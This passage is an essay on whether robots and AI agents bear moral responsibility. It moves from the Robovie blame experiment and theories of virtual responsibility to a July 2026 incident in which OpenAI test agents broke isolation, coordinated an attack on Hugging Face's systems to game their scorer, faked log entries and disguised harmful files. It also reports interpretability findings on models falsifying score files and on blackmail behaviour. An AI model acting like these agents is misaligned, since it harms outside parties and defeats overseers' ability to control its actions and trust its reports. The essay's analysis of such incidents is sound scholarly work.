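The figure of 65 per cent is also imprecise. With a sample of 40, the true share among similar students could be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent. Students who blamed Robovie only very slightly would still count as holding it accountable to "some degree". Robovie also told some of the students who objected that it was responsible, so their answers may partly reflect what it said. The students had just argued with Robovie, whereas they only had to imagine the human and the vending machine.

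The psychologists suggest that people may come to see social robots as a new kind of being, somewhere between machines and humans. An average rating between the two is weak evidence for this. If half the students had given Robovie a 1 and half a 7, the average would have been 4, even though nobody thought it was in between. Better evidence comes from asking the students directly what Robovie was. Ackerman says they split evenly between those who called it a technology and those who placed it between a technology and a living being.

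### Accusing the wrong party

Kahn and colleagues give "You cheated!" and "I think you rigged the test" as examples of how a student might accuse Robovie. A student who said this was right that someone was deceiving her, but she was accusing the wrong party. The psychologists had rigged the test by settling on a score of five before she came in, so Robovie had not miscounted.

Sullins would class Robovie as a telerobot, so any praise or blame belongs to people, though it is less obvious which ones. The operator made the robot speak, but the psychologists wrote the lines and decided the result. They also had a respectable reason for the deception and ended it within about an hour. If a fairground owner used the same robot and script to avoid paying out prizes, he would be a cheat, and so perhaps would an operator who knew the script's purpose, but the robot would be no more to blame than it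 was in the laboratory.

The students reasonably mistook Robovie's apparent autonomy for operational autonomy, since the experimenter had treated the robot as a colleague. They could have found out the truth by looking in the other room. Their mistake did not concern whether Robovie had a mind, so it did not raise the problem of other minds.

### Other experiments on blame

Kahn and colleagues gave every student the same robot with the same script, so their study cannot show whether students blamed it because it appeared autonomous. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, summarise several results from later studies that compared machines differing in apparent autonomy. People hold crime-prediction systems more responsible when the systems are more autonomous. They hold a robot more responsible for its decision in a moral dilemma when they think it is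 more able to plan or feel. They are also more willing to punish a robot that looks more human, because they credit it with more thought. People also seem to blame a military robot more for a civilian's death if they have read that it is more advanced.

Machines still tend to get less blame than people do. In an experiment by Monroe and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues describe, participants judged five kinds of agent that had broken various norms. They blamed a normal human and a cyborg most. They blamed an "advanced robot" less, but its score was still close to the middle of the scale. In another experiment, by Stuart and Kneer, a human, a company or a robot decided to use a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Participants blamed the robot somewhat, but less than they blamed the human or the company.

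People may blame a machine because they think it knew what it was doing. Kneer explored this explanation with 513 participants, who read about a human, a group or an AI that knowingly risked causing substantial harm. Written stories are a limited way to test it, because if a story makes clear that the robot knew about the risk, readers who say it knew may only be accepting the story. The students in the Robovie experiment, by contrast, had to work out for themselves what the robot knew.

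Ladak and colleagues asked about real AI systems instead of imaginary ones. Their 975 participants matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The researchers averaged the two ratings to measure moral agency.

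Among the AI systems, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car got the highest rating for moral agency, about the same as a chimpanzee and below a corporation and an adult human. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, got the lowest. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

Participants gave Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, the highest rating for planning and self-control but a fairly low one for moral agency, so the car's moral agency rating does not mean that people see a driver's mind in it. Perhaps they rated the car higher than Cicero on moral agency because it is easier to imagine a car killing someone than a board-game program doing so. Someone who thinks only about how terrible a crash would be may give the car a high score on the first question. Being rated as responsible as a chimpanzee also implies little responsibility,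 since people do not put chimpanzees on trial.

These researchers worry that people who blame machines will blame the makers less. Ladak and colleagues warn that this could happen if people come to see a chatbot or a car as a moral agent to the same degree as a corporation, a level that even the Tesla did not reach. But people can blame a machine more without blaming anyone else less. Suppose people's blame for a robot rises from 2 to 5 on a seven-point scale when they learn that it chose its own route. They have shifted blame from the manufacturer to the robot if their blame for the manufacturer falls from 6 to 3, but not if it stays at 6. An experiment has to measure blame for both to tell the difference, but the students in the Robovie experiment rated only the robot, the human and the vending machine.

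### Virtual blame

People's readiness to blame a robot does not show that they should. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that a special kind of blame would be justified if the robot appeared to be a moral agent.

Like Tollon and Danaher, Coeckelbergh starts from the fact that people judge one another without seeing into one another's minds. Even a court deciding whether a killer was responsible can only reconstruct the crime and try to imagine what the killer was thinking. Coeckelbergh therefore proposes to go by appearances openly. He calls the agency and responsibility that people ascribe this way "virtual", and he thinks people are justified in ascribing them to a machine to the extent that it appears similar to themselves.

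Virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame and virtual punishment. Designers could build a robot that looks unhappy when people scold it, and it would not matter whether the robot felt anything. Coeckelbergh sees little point in punishing robots this way. It might satisfy a wish for revenge without hurting anyone, but he suspects it would make society less humane.

In 2009 he did not think that any robot appeared to be a moral agent, so he wanted people to blame the users and designers when something went wrong. The Robovie experiment suggests that a robot can appear to be a moral agent more easily than he supposed. A person in another room had Robovie make small talk and act stubbornly, and that was enough for most of the students to give it some of the blame, even without it looking like a free and rational being.

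Coeckelbergh's comparison of moral life to the theatre counts against the conclusion that the students did nothing wrong, though his view seems at first to imply it. Robovie looked responsible, and could even say that it was, so on his view they were justified in holding it virtually responsible. He points out that an audience does not ask whether a good actor really has his character's desires. But the audience also knows it is watching a play, so it does not treat a murder on stage as a real crime. The students did not know that they were watching a performance, and were more like a child who is furious with a ventriloquist's dummy for insulting her.

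His better reply is that there are good and bad ways to ascribe virtual responsibility, because some reconstructions of an event are more adequate than others. An account of the game that includes the operator and the script is clearly more adequate than one that stops at the robot. The students should therefore have changed their minds when the interviewer told them about the operator.

It is harder for Coeckelbergh to say that people had been mistaken until then. They were mistaken only if there was a fact about who was responsible that did not depend on how things looked to them. He prefers to remain agnostic about what goes on inside a machine, but he can do that and still accept that somebody was operating Robovie. He relies on facts of this kind himself when he distinguishes characters in virtual worlds that are run by software from those connected to a real human being.

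If Coeckelbergh accepts this, he can say that the students had good reason to blame Robovie but were wrong to think it was responsible. But then appearances no longer settle who is responsible, even in the virtual sense. And if an appearance can be false because of a hidden operator, a critic will ask why it cannot also be false because of a hidden lack of reasons or feelings. Coeckelbergh could answer that people can discover an operator but cannot discover whether a robot has feelings. This would explain why people should look for operators, but it would not show that feelings are irrelevant.

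### Two mistakes about who is in control

People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that someone is operating a machine that is running on its own. Suppose a company's delivery robots usually steer themselves but sometimes have a remote driver, and one knocks down a cyclist.

If a robot's driver was steering carelessly but everyone believes the robot was steering itself, she escapes blame and may do it again. Time drew this lesson from the Robovie experiment, warning that if robots are to blame, then in effect nobody is. If the robot was steering itself but everyone believes the driver was in control, she may lose her job for something she did not do, and the fault in the steering program remains.

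| What people believe | What really happened | Who escapes scrutiny | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot steered itself | A driver steered it | The driver and her managers | The cyclist and later victims |
| A driver steered it | The robot steered itself | Those who built and tested the program | The driver and later victims |
| The robot is only a tool | The robot governs itself | The robot | The robot and the cyclist |

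In the third row, the robot can examine and revise its own values, which is more than a delivery robot needs to do. It would escape blame but lose the chance to defend itself, and the company might wipe its memory without asking why it acted as it did. The cyclist would lose the chance to demand the robot's reasons.

The first two mistakes both harm later victims, because in each case the company corrects the wrong thing. The law can cover some of the cyclist's costs by making the company pay, regardless of who was steering. But a payment does not clear the driver's name or help the cyclist find out what happened.

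Usually only the company knows who was steering. It can benefit from blaming the robot when its drivers are badly trained, or from blaming a driver when the robot's program is faulty. Coeckelbergh's interim advice that users and designers must show they are not responsible is therefore reasonable when applied to the company. It would be unfair to the driver, who may be unable to prove her innocence without records that her employer keeps.

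### Machines that look like what they are

Both mistakes would be rarer if people could tell what a machine was by looking at it. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) recommend that designers make AI systems that tend to prompt reactions suited to their real moral status, and avoid making any whose moral status is unclear.

They are discussing the consideration that people owe a machine, not the blame it deserves. They argue that one being can deserve more consideration than another only if the two differ in some relevant way. They think only psychological and social differences are relevant, so being made of silicon or built by someone does not matter in itself. Some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any relevant way and would therefore deserve similar consideration. Their makers might owe them more than they owe human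 strangers, as parents owe more to their own children. A designer who made such a being look like a filing cabinet would be inviting people to mistreat it.

The first rule extends naturally to blame, so a machine should prompt people to blame it only as far as it deserves blame, and should not distract them from others who deserve it. The experiment's design deliberately broke this extended rule, since Robovie's script hid the operator and had the robot claim responsibility for the score. Following the rule would have been easy, because a light on the robot's chest could have shown that someone was operating it, and Robovie could have told a student who objected how to reach that person.

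Schwitzgebel and Garza differ most from Coeckelbergh on this point. Coeckelbergh observes that designers can give a machine whatever mask they like, and that a convincing mask is enough to justify virtual blame. Schwitzgebel and Garza offer a reason to criticise the mask. If a delivery robot lay beside the injured cyclist and apologised as though the accident were its fault, people could complain to the company about the apology as well as the accident.

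Another advantage of the rule is that researchers can test whether a design follows it. They could repeat the Robovie experiment and tell half the students about the operator before the game. If about 65 per cent of those students still held the robot accountable, telling them would not have been enough. The interviewer should also ask about the operator and the psychologists, to find out whether students who did not blame the robot blamed someone else.

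The rule is hardest to follow when nobody knows a machine's real status. Schwitzgebel and Garza would prefer that designers not build such machines, but that might mean giving up many useful ones. They also warn that moral intuitions and theories developed in a world without AI may fail when people apply them to very unusual minds. Designers would be relying on those same intuitions and theories to decide which cases are clear.

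Designers can more easily show who is in control, though this still takes some care. A driver may watch ten delivery robots and take over one of them for a few seconds at a crossing. A sign saying that the robot has a human operator would be true, but it would mislead people most of the time, when the robot is steering itself. A cyclist hit by the robot needs to know who was steering at that moment, which a light could show if it came on only while the driver had the controls.

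## The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no human controlling them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills. It later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that such agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Investigators from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

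An "agent" here is a single run of a language model on a single task. The model writes some reasoning, gives a command to a computer, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes or uses up its budget. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were runs of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

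### Who chose what

OpenAI's staff told each agent to break into a piece of test software through one particular flaw, and warned it in the instructions that any other method would fail. The agents chose the steps themselves, and nobody asked them to do anything to Hugging Face. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

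The agents' training may help explain their persistence. Elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and the training then reinforced it. So people created the incentives as well as the task, though they did not mean to encourage cheating. Johnson could argue, as she does about a program that plants worms, that even the agents' learning follows from what people designed. She may be right about their persistence, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

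The agents therefore had a good deal of operational autonomy, and many ran for several days. METR measures something similar, which it calls a model's time horizon. It collects tasks, records how long skilled people take to do them, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a model completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours, even if it finishes a four-hour task in ten minutes. The measure shows how much work people can hand over without stepping in, so a longer horizon means more operational autonomy.

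A longer time horizon does not mean more self-government, because a model's horizon can shorten when it begins to question what it is doing. Suppose a model with a four-hour horizon, which completes 50 of 100 four-hour tasks, starts to refuse any task it could finish only by breaking into someone else's computer. If it refuses 10 of the tasks it used to complete, its success rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and its time horizon drops below four hours.

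Some of the agents in July moved away from their original aims. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others ruined their own chances of passing the test to get information for the rest. More ordinary causes could explain what looks like agents revising their values. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings, and many of the agents that sacrificed their own runs thought they had already failed. Other agents also pressured them.

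OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system because its instructions did not cover doing so. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first dropped its objection, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" It had no reason to think the other agent could authorise anything. Similarly, a nurse who gives up her doubts whenever a colleague sounds confident isn't governing herself, even if nobody is supervising her.

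### What the agents were trying to do

METR inferred the agents' aims mainly from their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes for its own use as it works. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the program that would score their test, so they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but the disagreement may be slight, because METR found these two motives hard to tell apart.

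The attack was pointless even by the agents' own standards, because most of them already had an answer that would have earned full marks. They wrongly thought that the scorer would also check how they had got it. This mistake is good evidence that they had something like beliefs and aims. To predict the attack, an observer would have had to know how the agents thought the scorer worked. If she knew only how it really worked, she would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. The agents clearly had goals, but it is not obvious that they had the goal of doing good or harm, which Sullins's test of intention requires.

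METR found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and it found none that mistook the attack for part of the test. One agent gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This evidence contradicts Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but fits better with its claim that the AI was just completing a task. An employee who knowingly breaks into a rival's office to meet a sales target is usually to blame, even if he too bears no malice.

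Moral doubts seldom made much difference to what the agents did. A few refused to take part. Another kept using Hugging Face credentials it had no right to use, but decided not to shut down the company's machines. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

### How far to trust written reasoning

All this evidence about motives comes from text, and what a model writes may not reflect what drives it. But we have some reason to trust the text. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models have had less opportunity to learn to make their reasoning look good. The agents also worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small faked entries, but they showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. They apparently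 did not expect the scorer to read it, which makes it more likely to be candid.

An agent's written reasoning can leave things out, and the agent may not understand its own motives. In such reasoning, METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from humans. Yet some agents gave harmful files harmless-looking descriptions, as a person hiding from humans would. They may have only been trying to get past automatic checks, or they may have had a motive they did not write down.

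Many of the transcripts were also millions of words or word-pieces long, and METR says nobody could have read everything by hand in the time available. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

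### Looking inside a model

The same month, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic published another kind of evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for concepts that a model uses without writing them down.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list through a series of layers. The final list determines which word the model is likely to produce next. The researchers took the list at a middle layer, *h*, and measured how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change the final list, both at that point in the text and at later points. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to get a grid of numbers, *J*. Multiplying *h* by *J* and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the model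 is disposed to produce at some point, whether or not it ever does.

For example, the researchers asked a Claude model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" scored highly inside the model, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the model was using the pattern to reach its answer. Ned Block's look-up machine would have had no such intermediate step to change.

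The method can also detect signs of an intention. In a case from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company asked a model to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead typed false figures into the score file. As it did so, the word "manipulation" scored highly in the method's reading of the model's internal activity. This suggests an intention to manipulate, but the model may have recognised the edit as manipulation without that recognition causing it to make the edit. To find out, researchers would have to remove the internal pattern associated with the word and see whether the model still made the edit.

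Another experiment shows how much a model's text can leave out. Gurnee and colleagues found which of two options a model preferred, then wrote the beginning of its answer so that it chose the other one. The word "BUT" scored highly inside the model, far higher than when they made it choose the option it preferred, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the choice they had given it. This was an ordinary answer and not a chain of thought, but it suggests that the agents' silence about a motive in July does not prove they lacked it.

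The method has serious limits. It detects only concepts that correspond to a single word or word-piece, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. The researchers also studied their own company's models, not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, has reproduced some of the findings on another model.

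### What this changes about other minds

People don't have this kind of access to each other's thoughts. Nobody can replace the thought of a spider in a nurse's head with the thought of an ant and listen to what she says next. Research like this could greatly reduce the thin doubt about what a machine is thinking on a particular occasion, perhaps to the point where that is easier to know about a machine than about a person. It also bears on part of the thick doubt, whether a machine thinks at all, because functionalists would count a state that the model can report, reason with and act on as a kind of thought.

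Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything, and Anthropic doubts that any experiment could settle the question. The method also gives a reason for caution, because it identifies patterns by what they make the model likely to say. When the researchers removed these patterns, a Claude model's descriptions of experience became flat and mechanical, whether it was describing its own experience or someone else's. The patterns therefore seem to help a model talk about experience in general, which a model that experiences nothing might also do.

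Developers can also change what researchers find inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues trained a Claude model only on what it would say if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then began to score highly inside it during ordinary tasks. On one test, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the patterns for these words, the score rose back to 0.22.

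The last step makes this more than an imitation of honesty, because the patterns were improving the model's conduct. But if a developer trained a model to talk about feelings, they might find words for feelings inside it in the same way. The objection that a model merely reproduces the signs of feeling it has learned would then apply to its internal patterns as well as its speech.

### Who answered for the attack

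OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and described several failures of its own. One of its teams had noticed an agent passing messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not see the significance of this. OpenAI was also not using its system for monitoring chains of thought on these tests. It estimated that the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), concluded from the company's technical report that it had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold.

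This makes it hard to argue that there was a responsibility gap. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing for more than a week, partly because it had left out safeguards that it already used in its public products. That weakens the case for applying Nyholm's exception for robots that people no longer control. It is less clear which individuals were at fault, because the company's account refers only to teams and leaders.

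According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents in much more depth, asking whether the agents deceived people, colluded, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. The questions about the agents' conduct could come from a criminal inquiry, and the question about training from a plane crash investigation. METR's own investigation was narrower because OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential material from the report.

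Neither organisation proposed to blame the agents. METR called one agent's actions "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive", as if describing a human wrongdoer, but did not discuss what the agent deserved. In Watson's terms, METR attributed the conduct to the agent without holding it accountable. OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, which resembles the isolation that Floridi suggested in place of punishment. One reader of METR's report asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour it.

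METR never questioned the research model, which OpenAI said was off limits even to its own researchers. People would think it very strange if a burglary inquiry locked up the chief suspect and never asked her why she did it. Not questioning the model is reasonable if everyone involved takes Strawson's objective attitude to it, as they seem to have done.

### The agent, the group or the model

Judging the agents one at a time may be a mistake, because most of them did a small piece of work that would have achieved little on its own. One coordinator handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had worked on something that traced back to it. The agents developed ways to claim a job, ask others to wait and veto a plan. Some also passed their notes to successors before their runs ended, so the project could continue without them.

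Sullins would apply his three tests to the group as a whole. The group was operationally autonomous, and its goals were sometimes clearer than those of its members. Many agents had no definite idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something useful to the others. The group also had something like responsibilities, but mostly to its own members. One agent told another to "please honor commit" when the other hesitated over a sacrifice it had promised.

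But the case for treating the group as a moral agent is weak. Its members overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to stop, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. Unlike a company, the group had hardly any procedures for making decisions and nobody to explain its conduct to outsiders. Its activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of its members, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running.

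But the group does help explain what its members did. When one agent thought of e-mailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, it asked the others first. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The group could also encourage action, as when the "GO" message prompted a reluctant agent to go ahead. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it.

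The members of a human gang have different characters, but nearly all the attackers here were runs of the same model, so the model is a third thing people might judge.

| What people might judge | Its part in the attack | What they could correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | Gave reasons, then joined or refused | Nothing, once its run had ended |
| The group | Divided the work and approved or vetoed plans | How agents communicate |
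| The research model | Supplied about 95 per cent of the attackers | Its dispositions, by training it again |

Correcting the model will do more to prevent another attack than correcting a single agent. But the agents that refused were probably runs of the same model as most of those that joined. They may have acted differently because they had read different messages, or because a model picks its words partly by chance. That makes it odd to honour one run and condemn another, though luck also affects which people ever face a serious temptation.

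### The case for and against moral agency

The case for calling such agents moral agents has become stronger since Sullins wrote. The July agents plausibly met the minimum that *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* sets for any agent. They pursued a goal for days, noticed which discoveries were important, chose between plans and switched plans when one failed.

The agents also showed some grasp of moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a responsible agent must recognise a sensible range of reasons, including moral ones, but need only be able to act on some of them, since people who do wrong often know better. The agents often recognised that the attack was wrong or outside their task, and occasionally held back for that reason. On this part of the theory, their bad conduct does not excuse them from responsibility. *Black Box Deployed* requires agents to maintain ethical objectives, which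 the July agents plainly failed to do. But a thief also fails this requirement and is still a moral agent, so it is better suited to deciding which agents to trust.

The objection that engineers chose the agents' values is weaker here than for most robots. Gudmunsen counts only intentional shaping as design, and OpenAI did not intend its training to encourage cheating. In this respect the training was more like a bad upbringing than like Diana's plan for Ernie, so if the agents were not responsible for cheating, it must be for some other reason.

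One possible reason is that their values were too unstable to be their own. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise computer infrastructure, and found that giving it the setup and instructions used for ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, a Claude model that had discovered an executive's affair never used it for blackmail, but sometimes did when researchers switched off its internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on suspecting a test. People also behave better when they think someone is watching, but a person whose honesty depended this much on a page of instructions would hardly seem to have principles.

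Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) would say that the agents only behaved and did not act, because a program has no beliefs, desires or reasons. The spider experiment and the agents' mistake about the scorer make this harder to defend, at least if a belief is a state that a system uses to decide what to do. Critics can reply that such a state is only a cause that people call a reason, but they then have to explain what more there is to a human reason. The obvious answer, which is Véliz's view, is that things matter to people because people can feel. No evidence from July counts for or against that view.

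Another objection is practical and doesn't depend on feeling. To hold someone to account, others must be able to put the complaint to whoever did the deed. When an agent's run ended in July, no memory of attacking Hugging Face remained, except perhaps in notes that other agents could read. A new run of the same model could study the transcript and offer an explanation, but it would be interpreting the record much as METR did. If companies give their agents memory that lasts between tasks, an agent might be able to answer for what it did the week before.
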